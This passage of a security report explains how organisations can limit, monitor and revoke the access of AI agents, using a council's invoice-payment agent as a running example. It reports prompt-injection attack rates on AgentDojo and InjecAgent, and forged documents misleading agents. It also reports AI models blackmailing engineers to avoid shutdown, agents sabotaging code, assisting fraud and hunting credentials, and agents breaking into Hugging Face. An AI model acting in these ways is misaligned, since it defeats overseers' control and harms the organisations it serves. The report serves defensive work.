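Permissions also build up over time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of a task. With an ordinary allowlist, the agent can still access that file for the rest of the run. The same happens with account permissions over months. If the council let the agent write to the general ledger for the year-end accounts in March, the agent might still have that access in December, just as auditors found former employees who had kept their access.

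### Setting permissions for each task

Several research groups have tried to make permissions last only as long as the tasks that need them. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies Hardy's idea to every tool call. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose, and a separate program checks seven conditions before issuing a signed token for that call. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to read the balance. The recipient must also appear in a source the organisation trusts, such as the user's own request, so an account number found only in an outside document does not qualify.

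*MetaPermit* (2026) points out that a system that blocked every call would stop every attack. Useful tests therefore also measure how much of the user's work gets done. Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases). The arrows show the change when they added AgentCap.

| Test and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed despite an attack | Fall in completion with no attack |
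|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents under Progent completed 68% of tasks when no one was attacking, compared with 78% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls.

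These are good results, but they probably overstate how well AgentCap would work in practice. Suresh and Gao wrote the rules by hand from the tools' specifications and the test's list of user tasks. They froze the rules before running the tests, but few organisations will have such a complete list of what their agents will be asked to do. They also ran each test only once, on attacks that nobody had adapted to these rules.

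For the council, the check on where a value came from would stop a forged invoice from redirecting a payment, because the forger's account number would not be in the supplier file. The check can't distinguish genuine from forged requests to change the supplier file, because a genuine new account number also comes from outside. It would refuse all such requests, and a person would have to decide.

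*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes another system that checks the details of each call, such as the account number and amount, against the user's task. If they don't match, the system asks the user.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much task limits add to role limits. The test used 600 invented office tasks in six departments, and 15 permissions weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, for a total weight of 31. The measure is:

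exposure removed = total weight of the permissions withheld ÷ 31

Limiting an agent to a single permission of weight 2 would remove 29 ÷ 31, or 94%, of the exposure. Limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% on average. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the average to 84.4%.

The measure also counts permissions that the model withheld by mistake. In 21% of the test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed, which is above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. Someone who can alter the task description can also cause the model to grant too much access. Still, the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% suggests that a role designed for a whole department is a poor fit for an agent. The council has an easier job than Noyan's imaginary company because the council's agent does only one kind of work.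 A role made for that agent would already be nearly as narrow as a limit set for each task.

Tight limits can also make agents slower and more expensive. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with and without the kind of restrictions companies use. The strictest setting limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator powers. Every agent did worse under it, but the effects on success rate and cost varied. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%.

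Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules, so some of the loss was unavoidable. Blocked agents mostly ran out of time or gave wrong answers, and seldom stopped early. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and an agent that knew its limits might waste less effort. For the council, a wrong answer could be worse than a refusal, because an invoice agent that cannot read a purchase order might approve the invoice anyway.

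### Read-only access, caps and delays

An organisation that can't set permissions for each task can still use simpler limits. Read-only access is the most effective, because it means the agent can't have changed any table. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can search and read files without asking anyone. The council's agent could read invoices and prepare a list of proposed payments for an officer to enter, though this would take up the officer's time. Read-only access also doesn't prevent copying, which the council's log would miss. It is much safer if the agent has no way to send data out, such as email or open web access.

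Caps limit how much harm an agent can do before someone notices. Suppose the council limits the agent to £50,000 of payments a day:

largest possible loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

The council took 42 days to discover the altered bank details. Over that time, the cap would allow a loss of £2.1 million. Finding the problem in two days would reduce this to £100,000 under the same cap.

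Limits on the number of calls are even weaker when one call can do serious damage, as at PocketOS. In one of Suresh and Gao's tests, a comparison system restricted only how long permissions lasted and how often the agent could use them. It allowed eight calls before the allowance ran out, because it could not distinguish harmful calls from useful ones.

Delays make some actions reversible. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before a deletion. The council could wait five working days before paying into a new bank account. The delay only helps if someone checks the new account details in that time, so the council should also notify the supplier at its old address.

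### Human approval

Money paid to a fraudster and deleted files can be impossible to recover, so many organisations require a person to approve payments and deletions. This is separation of privilege with a human holding the second key, which the agent must not be able to use. Crane proposes confirmation by text message or email, or some other step that an agent can't complete.

An approval should apply to one exact action. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), an approval is a credential that works once and only for the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can swap in a different command afterwards. Jing tested a design that combined this with separate programs for planning, checking, running and auditing. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the design also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

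The weak point of human approval is that people may approve requests without reading them. NIST warns of this, and Anthropic's figures from its coding agent support the warning. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but that figure alone proves little because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

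The council's staff would probably do better than testers working on an invented project, because a finance officer approving a real payment has more to lose. But the decline during a session is a reason to keep requests rare. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for a whole task. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions, although they may reject many plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous.

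Anthropic's alternative is to have another model review each command. In the same experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic sells this product and ran or commissioned the tests, but it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

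The council could combine the two, with automatic rules for routine invoices and an officer's approval for the few changes to suppliers' bank details each week. The officer should see the old and new account numbers side by side and call the supplier on a number already on file. Approving the change after reading only the agent's summary would add little protection, because an agent misled by a forged letter would probably write a convincing summary.

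### Harms that narrow permissions still allow

The change on day 3 was to the supplier table, one of the two tables the agent needs, so reducing its access from 12 tables to those two would have made the investigation easier but would not have prevented the change. The council could prevent such changes by removing the agent's access to that table too, but an agent that is allowed to approve invoices could still approve a false one, or a genuine one twice.

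Payment caps have a similar gap. An agent limited to £5,000 per payment can make four payments of £4,900. A monthly cap on the total paid to each supplier would catch this, but not if each payment went to a different supplier.

An agent that is allowed to send messages can also leak anything it has to read for its work. For example, it could include a supplier's bank details in an ordinary email about a late invoice.

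An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden tool call. In Suresh and Gao's tests, some of the attacks that still worked aimed only to change what the agent wrote to its user. A misled agent could tell an officer that a forged invoice was genuine, and the officer would then pay it from their own account.

Permission checks can also miss changes in circumstances. *Trust Is Not a Score* notes that a call may be permitted even though the evidence that justified it is out of date. If an officer approves a payment on Monday and the council cancels the contract on Tuesday, the agent still has permission to pay on Wednesday.

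## Detecting misuse by an agent with valid access

An agent with narrow permissions can still damage the records it works on, so an organisation also needs a way to notice when a permitted action does harm. The usual signs of a break-in are missing because the agent signs in with a valid credential, from its normal machine, and makes the kinds of request it makes every day. The council's log entry for 02:14 on day 3 looks normal because it shows an authorised account changing a supplier record, which that account does all the time.

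Security researchers have long studied the same problem in people. They call it insider threat, meaning harm caused by someone with valid access, whether on purpose or by mistake.

### Evidence from human insiders

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001. In each one, a court convicted the insider or found them liable. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on the collection to recommend 22 practices for managing insiders.

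In one case, a senior financial analyst at a lender came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a USB drive. Over two years, the analyst took and sold more than two million records. The employer noticed the weekend visits but thought the analyst was hardworking. A single download might have had an innocent explanation, but downloads repeated over several weeks were suspicious.

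The collection is biased because it contains only insiders who were caught and taken to court. It is good evidence of what insiders do and how their employers missed it, but not of how common insider misuse is.

The best recent figures on how long misuse goes unnoticed come from fraud investigators. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Billing schemes, the type closest to the council's problem, typically lasted 14 months. About 44% of the frauds ran for more than a year, so an organisation that kept its logs for one year, as the new US federal baseline requires, would have lost the earliest entries in those cases. These figures exclude undetected frauds.

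Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, gives a shorter figure of 67 days. This is the average time to contain an incident, not the time before anyone noticed it, so it does not contradict the fraud figures. More than half of the incidents were also due to carelessness, which people have less reason to hide than fraud. DTEX, which sells products for managing insider risk, sponsored the study.

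Tips exposed 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Over half of the tips came from employees, who may have seen a colleague behaving oddly. Employees have less chance to notice anything odd about an agent that works overnight with no one watching. But 11% of the tips came from vendors, whose tips should be just as good at exposing misuse by agents. A supplier that has not been paid will complain whether a person or an agent changed the account number.

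### Building a baseline of normal behaviour

The main technical method is to learn what each user normally does and flag anything unusual. Gardner and colleagues list three decisions an organisation has to make first: which data to collect, how long to collect it before using it, and which tools to use. A simple version then compares each day's activity with the average:

score = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

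The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies. Suppose the invoice agent has its own account and makes 200 changes on an average night, with a standard deviation of 20. A night with 290 changes would be 4.5 standard deviations above average and would set off an alarm with a threshold of 3. One wrongful change to a supplier's bank details would raise the count from 200 to 201, which is only 0.05 standard deviations above average, so it would not set off the alarm.

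Counting actions is therefore a good way to catch bulk copying or an agent stuck in a loop, but it will miss a single bad change. Catching that requires a baseline with more detail about each action.

| Log field | What the baseline can learn | In the council's finance log? |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a single user | Whose habits these are | No, seven users share SVC_FIN |
| Time | Usual working hours | Yes |
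| Type of action and item | Usual kind of work | Changes only |
| Amount of data read | Usual volume of reading | No |
| Network address | Usual machine | Login records only, for 30 days |
| Outcome | Usual rate of refused requests | No |

The shared account hinders detection the most, because a baseline for SVC_FIN would combine the activity of all seven users. In the invented figures used earlier to estimate who made the 02:14 change, about 17% of all changes under SVC_FIN fall between 02:00 and 03:00, four times the share of an average hour. The baseline would therefore treat that hour as the account's busiest and most normal time. If a finance officer had a separate account, a change at 02:14 under that account would stand out.

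Gardner and colleagues warn that a short learning period may miss ordinary peaks, while a long one is more likely to include misuse, which would then count as normal. The council's agent probably has a peak at the end of the financial year, which a baseline built in June would not include. If the council had started its baseline on day 1, the altered bank details on day 3 would have become part of it.

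Another approach is to compare users with colleagues who do the same job. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that the features listed in a detector's explanation for flagging a user depended on whom the user was compared with. An investigator should therefore treat an alarm's explanation as a lead to check. For an agent, the obvious colleagues are other copies of the same agent. But a forged letter that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest, and each would still look normal compared with the others.

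The council can't avoid this work by buying a ready-made baseline. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that a detector trained at one company rarely transfers to another because roles and working habits differ so much. But an invoice agent should be easier to model than a person, since it does one kind of work. Monitoring it also raises fewer privacy problems, provided the council protects the suppliers' data in the records.

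### How well detectors do in tests

Few employers will give researchers logs of their staff's behaviour, so most tests use invented data. The standard collection is CERT's synthetic datasets, which Glasser and Lindauer built for a US military research programme and describe in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). Their software simulates employees with friends, interests and varying job satisfaction, and generates the logs such people might leave. The researchers then add a few insiders, following scenarios developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have been laid off becomes less punctual and starts uploading company documents to Dropbox.

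One widely used version, r4.2, covers 1,000 simulated users over 17 months. It contains 70 insiders and 7,323 malicious actions, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds:

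F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors scored an average of 0.99 out of 1 on CERT data. The average fell to 0.83 on a harder dataset they built, in which language models played the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month and carried out 15 kinds of insider attack.

Some results on CERT data are lower than 0.99. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, gives 0.89 as the best reported score on version r6.2. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that raised 6.32 false alarms a day on version r4.2, compared with 79.72 for a simpler fixed-rule system. It argues that analysts often need to identify the insider's account more than they need to classify every day's activity correctly. The paper also incorrectly calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset".

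That mistake matters because normal behaviour is the hardest part to invent. *Facade* (2024), which describes a detector for large organisations, says that CERT's innocent users act more predictably than real staff, so detectors may raise far more false alarms at a real company. Version r6.2 also has only five insiders, too few to support general conclusions. Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that their data can confirm, for example, that a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not that such people are more likely to be malicious.

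Flynt's newer benchmark tests how well ten language models can find three insiders in a simulation of 51 days at a company. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how much innocent activity they flagged in a first pass. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then signs in under that employee's name. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the victim. An investigator could similarly blame a finance officer for the actions of an agent that runs under the officer's login.

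All of these datasets simulate human insiders. Even the language models in Yu and colleagues' test played people with jobs and personalities. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same detectors would catch a misbehaving invoice agent.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that works as well on real agents as it does in the laboratory will mostly raise false alarms, because harmful actions are so rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a month, or about 23 a minute, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

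- true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Someone who investigated every alarm would find one harmful action in about every 112. At ten minutes per alarm, the work would take 168 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

Improving the detector's catch rate barely helps. Even if it caught all 10 harmful actions, the share of real alarms would rise only to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 9 in every million harmless actions, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

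The base-rate problem is that when misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. At 1 in 100,000, the share would be 66%. The paper also cites studies suggesting that most people who monitor power stations and factories would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

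The problem also makes laboratory results look better than they are. In Flynt's data, 106 of 2,904 records (3.7%) relate to an insider. The detector in the example would raise about 95 true alarms and 3 false ones on this data, so 97% of its alarms would be real, compared with less than 1% on the million actions.

One remedy is to run a second check on everything the detector flags. If that check kept 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms would remain, a manageable number. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second check can also miss some kinds of misuse altogether. Flynt found that requiring two separate signals excluded careless insiders who left only one, such as an employee who pasted a password into a description of some code.

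The other remedy is to watch fewer actions. The council has only a few changes to suppliers' bank details each week, so an officer can check every one without needing a detector to choose among them.

### Which controls for employees work on agents

Separation of duties, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege to jobs, works well for AI agents too. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who wrote cheques to himself, changed the payees' names in the accounting system and altered the bank statements to match. He could do this because nobody else had to verify his changes. An agent that could enter a supplier, approve the invoice and reconcile the payment would be in the same position.

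Two-person approval also works with agents, though partly for a different reason than with employees. It discourages misconduct by employees because a dishonest person would need an accomplice. With an agent, it helps mainly because the second party may spot a mistake, so the second party must not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each reviewer misses one forged letter in ten. Two independent reviewers would both miss one in a hundred, while two copies of the same model might both miss the same one in ten.

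When an agent's job ends, someone also has to close its accounts and end any open sessions, as they would for a departing employee.

Personal warning signs are much less useful for agents. In the CERT cases, the most common sources of stress were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245). A personnel department knows about both and can tell the security team. ACFE's investigators reported that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, although such signs are easier to see once someone knows the person is guilty. An agent has no debts, grievances or new job with a competitor. The nearest equivalents are technical, such as a rise in refused requests or a search for other credentials, and the council's finance log records neither.

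Deterrence is the measure that transfers least well from employees to AI agents. Employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison for misusing their access. There is no good reason to expect these threats to restrain an agent, though they can still restrain the people who set its tasks.

Agents also work much faster than employees. In ACFE's cases, the typical fraud cost $9,400 a month, so a monthly review can limit the damage. At 40 calls a minute, an agent could alter 2,400 supplier records in an hour.

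Organisations may also run many copies of one agent. Because the copies share the same faults, many can go wrong in the same way at the same time, which a manager would not normally expect of employees. In an extreme example in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

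Finally, an agent's behaviour can change suddenly when its supplier updates the model. Yu and colleagues found that every detector they tested did significantly worse when the behaviour in the logs shifted. An update could therefore cause many false alarms, or make the old baseline useless for spotting real problems. The council should run each new version on a fixed set of old invoices in a test copy of the system. It should then start a new baseline, and have staff check more of the agent's work until that baseline is ready.

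### Should agents count as insiders?

Some research suggests that an agent can act as if it had a motive. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. This behaviour resembles that of employees who turn on an employer that is dismissing them.

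That result is now mostly of historical interest for Anthropic's own models. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on this evaluation, meaning none of them resorts to blackmail. Anthropic believes the original behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These are case studies, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they occur in ordinary use. Assisting fraud is the most relevant to the council, because a dishonest employee could ask the invoice agent for help.

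*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". It describes an agent that has learned a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals but passes its tests and does useful work until it meets a situation the tests did not cover. The survey's claim that no test before deployment can detect this kind of agent is true only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves well in every test. Anthropic's tests did expose the blackmail, and the company then changed its training.

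There are reasonable objections to calling agents insiders. Glasser and Lindauer wrote in 2013 that insider threats are "about the actions of humans and not machines", and Gardner and colleagues define an insider as an individual. The word also suggests malice, whereas an agent that changes a bank account after reading a forged letter is mistaken. However, the field's definition has come to include honest mistakes, which weakens the second objection.

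The insider label can also be applied too broadly. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion as an example, but those agents broke in from outside, so to Hugging Face they were ordinary intruders.

The most practical objection to the label "insider" is that it could make organisations too lenient. Employers have to give staff some trust, privacy and freedom to do their jobs, but they owe an agent none of these. The council can record every request the agent makes, limit it to one task and test it on the same forged letter a hundred times, none of which it could reasonably do to a finance officer. A manager who thinks of the agent as a new member of staff may not use these controls. The label is a useful reminder that valid access is not proof of good behaviour, but it is a poor guide to why agents go wrong or how much freedom they should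 have.

### Checking results instead of actions

The council can also look for harm directly by checking whether its records and payments are correct. These checks don't need an action log, so they work on a legacy system and catch mistakes by people and programs as well as agents.

Suppose day 1 is the first of the month and the council copies its supplier table at 06:00 every morning. The council pays the supplier's next invoice on day 10. The supplier sends an account statement at the end of the month, and a finance officer compares it with the council's records on day 35. The table compares what each check would have found with the actual discovery on day 45.

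| Check | What it would have found | When |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing copies of the supplier table | The old and new account numbers | Day 3, at 06:00 |
| Calling the supplier about each change | The supplier had not asked for a new account | Day 3, in office hours |
| Reconciling with the bank's statement | Nothing | Never |
| Reconciling with the supplier's statement | An invoice the supplier had not received payment for | Day 35 |
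| Decoy supplier records | Probably nothing | Never |

Comparing copies of a database table, known as snapshots, is the fastest way for the council to notice the change. It would work like this:

1. A program exports the supplier table and saves it where the agent cannot alter it.
2. It compares each supplier's account number with the previous day's copy.
3. It sends a finance officer a list of the differences.
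4. The officer matches each difference with an approved request, and investigates any that have none.

The first comparison after the change would have run less than four hours later, a week before the council paid the invoice. It would also have shown the old account number, which the finance log does not keep. A comparison shows only what differs between two moments, so it can't show who made a change.

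The request may be forged, so the council should also call the supplier on the number already on file. If a busy office did this weekly instead of daily, it would still have caught the problem by about day 7, in time to stop the payment. As an extra safeguard, the council could include the last four digits of the receiving account in the notice it sends with each payment. The supplier could then have spotted the wrong account on day 10, although the money would already have left.

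Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records that should match. Organisations usually compare their own accounts with their bank statements. That check would have missed this problem, because the council's accounts and its bank statement both showed a payment of the right amount on day 10. The supplier never received the money, so only its records would have differed.

In ACFE's study, frauds detected by reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 7 months for those detected by automated transaction monitoring and 12 for those detected by tips. Some of this difference may reflect the types of fraud that each method tends to find. Even 7 or 8 months is a long time, so the council should reconcile its largest suppliers' accounts every month. Whoever reconciles them should get the statements directly from the bank and the suppliers, because the executive director in the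 CERT case had falsified the bank statements. The invoice agent should not prepare either set of records being compared.

A decoy is a false record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The council could add five invented suppliers to its table and investigate any change to them. Decoys would probably not have caught the change on day 3, which affected one real supplier. They are better at catching widespread damage. If the council has 500 real suppliers and a faulty agent alters 100 records at random, it has about a 67% chance of altering at least one decoy. The morning comparison would detect all 100 changes anyway, so decoys add little in that case.

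They are more useful for detecting copying, which snapshots and reconciliation can't reveal. The council could add an invented employee to the payroll file, with an email address that it uses for nothing else. A message to that address would probably mean that someone had copied the file. One might take months to arrive or never come, so an empty inbox would not prove that the data was safe. A decoy password in a configuration file could give a much quicker warning, because the finance system already records logins. The password would belong to a new account with no permissions, and the council would set up an alert for any attempt to use it. If the agent looked for other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, and tried this one, the council could know within minutes.

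## Withdrawing an agent's access

An alarm within minutes is only useful if someone can then stop the agent. People often call this "switching it off", but the phrase covers four separate acts:

- stopping the process, which means ending the program that calls the model and runs its tool calls
- cancelling the agent's credentials
- removing permissions from the account it uses
- undoing what it has already done.

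Cancelling credentials and removing permissions are both forms of revocation, which means making a credential or permission stop working before it would have expired.

Doing only one of the four steps leaves gaps. If the council stops the agent software, anyone with a copy of the SVC_FIN password can still sign in, and the finance system may continue processing a batch of changes it has already accepted. If the council changes the password instead, a session that the agent opened earlier may stay open. Removing permissions deals with both problems on systems that check permissions at every request, but some systems check them only at sign-in. None of these steps restores the supplier's old account number.

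In an emergency, the council should first stop the agent software and block its machine at the firewall. Both steps take a minute or two and disturb nobody else. It can then revoke the credentials, which takes longer.

### Cancelling each type of credential

| Credential | How to cancel it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Change it or disable the account | Sessions that are already open |
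| API key | Delete or deactivate it at the service that issued it | The key, for seconds or minutes |
| OAuth refresh token | Revoke it at the authorisation server | Access tokens the agent already has |
| OAuth access token | Revoke it if the server allows this, or wait for it to expire | The token, often for up to an hour |
| Kerberos ticket | Disable the account so that it gets no new tickets | Existing tickets, often for up to ten hours, and open connections for longer |
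| Certificate | Have the issuer revoke it | The certificate, until it expires, on systems that don't check for revocation |

An old application may check a password only at sign-in. If the agent signed in at 17:00 and the council changed the password at 18:00, the agent could keep working all night. An administrator also has to end the open sessions, which on some old systems means restarting the application.

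An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request to a web service. Many never expire. Tenable, a security company, describes the access keys for Amazon's cloud service as "essentially permanent credentials". Deleting a key should end its use at once, but the key can keep working until the deletion reaches all of the provider's servers. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* measured this delay by deleting a key and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials, deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

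Google told users on its deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests, and it closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Google's service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds, so the delay isn't inevitable. Leon works for a company that sells security software, but anyone with a Google account can repeat the test. Google's usage graph groups requests made with any deleted key under the label "UNKNOWN", so an investigator can't tell whether a thief is still trying the stolen key or an old program is using another deleted one.

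Kerberos is a sign-in system common on Windows networks. A central server issues tickets, which programs present to the services they use. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* warns that someone may still be able to use existing tickets after their account is disabled. Microsoft advises a limit of 600 minutes, and a February 2026 security baseline, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 Kerberos service ticket maximum lifetime* (2026), still allows this. If the limit is set to 0, tickets never expire. Services check the ticket only when a connection opens, so an agent that stays connected can keep its access after its ticket expires.

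A certificate is a signed file that links a name to a cryptographic key. Its issuer can revoke it by publishing a notice, but any system that doesn't check for the notice will accept the certificate until it expires, which may be a year or more later. Credentials that last only an hour avoid most of this problem.

### How OAuth revocation works

An agent that uses OAuth often holds two tokens. It sends the access token with each request, and uses the longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (also known as RFC 7009), set out how to cancel either one:

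1. The agent software sends the token to a revocation address on the authorisation server, along with its own identification.
2. The server checks the identification and confirms that it issued the token to this software. If not, it refuses.
3. The server invalidates the token. There may be a delay before the change reaches all of the provider's servers.
4. If the token was a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same authorisation, if it can.
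5. The server replies with a success code.

The server sends the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. An administrator who pastes in the wrong string may therefore see a success message while the real token still works.

Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but for access tokens this is only a recommendation. Some access tokens are reference numbers, and the service receiving one checks with the authorisation server what it permits, so revocation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained, so the service can check them without contacting the authorisation server and cannot detect a revocation. For example, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and by default expire after an hour. Microsoft Q&A's *Revoking Azure AAD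 refresh token* says that customers can set a lifetime between 10 minutes and one day.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the token revocation procedure mainly for software that cancels its own tokens when it no longer needs them, for example when a user logs out, and say that it is not generally meant to counter theft. It is therefore awkward to use against a misbehaving agent, because the agent software may hold the only copy of the token. In that case, the organisation has to cancel the agent's authorisation through the server's administrator controls, if these are available.

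### Shared signals and why old systems ignore them

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved three specifications for sharing security updates between systems. It says that before then, a service that relied on another organisation's login could not receive these updates after the login, although sessions often last for days or weeks.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), one of the three, defines messages such as "session revoked" and "credential change", which covers events such as password resets and revoked certificates. The specification applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. If the council cancelled its agent's session, its identity system could send a message identifying that session to every service set up to receive such messages. Each service could then end its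 own session with the agent.

The OpenID Foundation says that Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted the specifications. A buyer should still ask which messages a product handles, because the foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) does not require products to support every use it describes.

The council's finance system checks passwords against its own list and manages its own sessions. It has no address for receiving these messages and no code for acting on them, and adding either would mean altering the program. A checkpoint could receive the message instead and refuse the agent's next request. Because the checkpoint holds the finance credential, this would cut the agent off from the finance system, provided the agent had no other route in.

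### How many actions an agent can take before it stops

The delays add up:

actions after discovery = action rate × (decision time + propagation time + remaining credential life)

Decision time runs from the discovery until someone gives the order to withdraw access. Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every system that must apply it. Remaining credential life is how long the credential still works after the order arrives, and is zero if the system can cancel it outright.

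Suppose the invoice agent used an access token that nobody could revoke, with 60 minutes left. Even if the council decided instantly to withdraw access and propagation took no time, the agent could make 2,400 more calls at 40 calls a minute. That is enough to alter each of the 500 suppliers' records more than four times. A 10-minute token would limit the agent to 400 calls, while a new 600-minute Kerberos ticket would allow 24,000.

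Decision time can matter much more than any of these. If an alarm went off at 02:14 and the first person with authority to act arrived at 08:30, the agent could make 15,040 calls before anyone gave the order. An on-call manager who decided within 15 minutes would prevent 14,440 of them. The council could also let certain alarms suspend the agent automatically. Since most alarms are false, it should probably reserve this for strong evidence, such as an attempt to use the decoy password.

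The formula covers only what happens after discovery. The council did not notice the altered bank details for 42 days, and better revocation would not have shortened that delay. The action rate may also rise if a thief has the credential, since a thief can work faster than the agent usually does. The number of calls is also a poor measure of damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with a single request, so nobody could have revoked its token in time.

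### When cancelling one account stops everyone

Changing the SVC_FIN password would lock out four employees and stop both nightly jobs until someone updates their settings. If one of the jobs prepares payments, suppliers might go unpaid. A manager who isn't sure the agent is at fault has an understandable reason to wait, although every hour allows another 2,400 calls. The manager may also worry about disrupting unlisted users of the account.

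If the agent had its own account, the council could disable it without affecting anyone else. With a shared account, it can still separate the work in stages:

1. Stop the agent software and block its machine from reaching the finance server.
2. Create new accounts for the jobs and the staff, and test them.
3. Lock SVC_FIN and end its open sessions.
4. Watch for anything that breaks. If something does, give it its own account.
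5. Delete SVC_FIN after the next month-end and year-end have passed without trouble.

The first step stops the agent but not someone who has copied the password, so the council should finish the next two in days rather than months. Locking is better than deleting at first because the council can undo a lock if an essential job fails. Tenable notes that Amazon customers can likewise deactivate an access key and reactivate it later, and that each user can have two keys, so they can install the new one before turning off the old.

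### What an agent can leave behind

Other credentials may still work after the council has cancelled every one it gave the agent. The agent may have copied a key into a script, started a sub-agent with its own token, scheduled a task or created an account. All of these can be part of ordinary work, so the agent need not have meant any harm. Without good records, an administrator can't compile a complete list of what the agent created.

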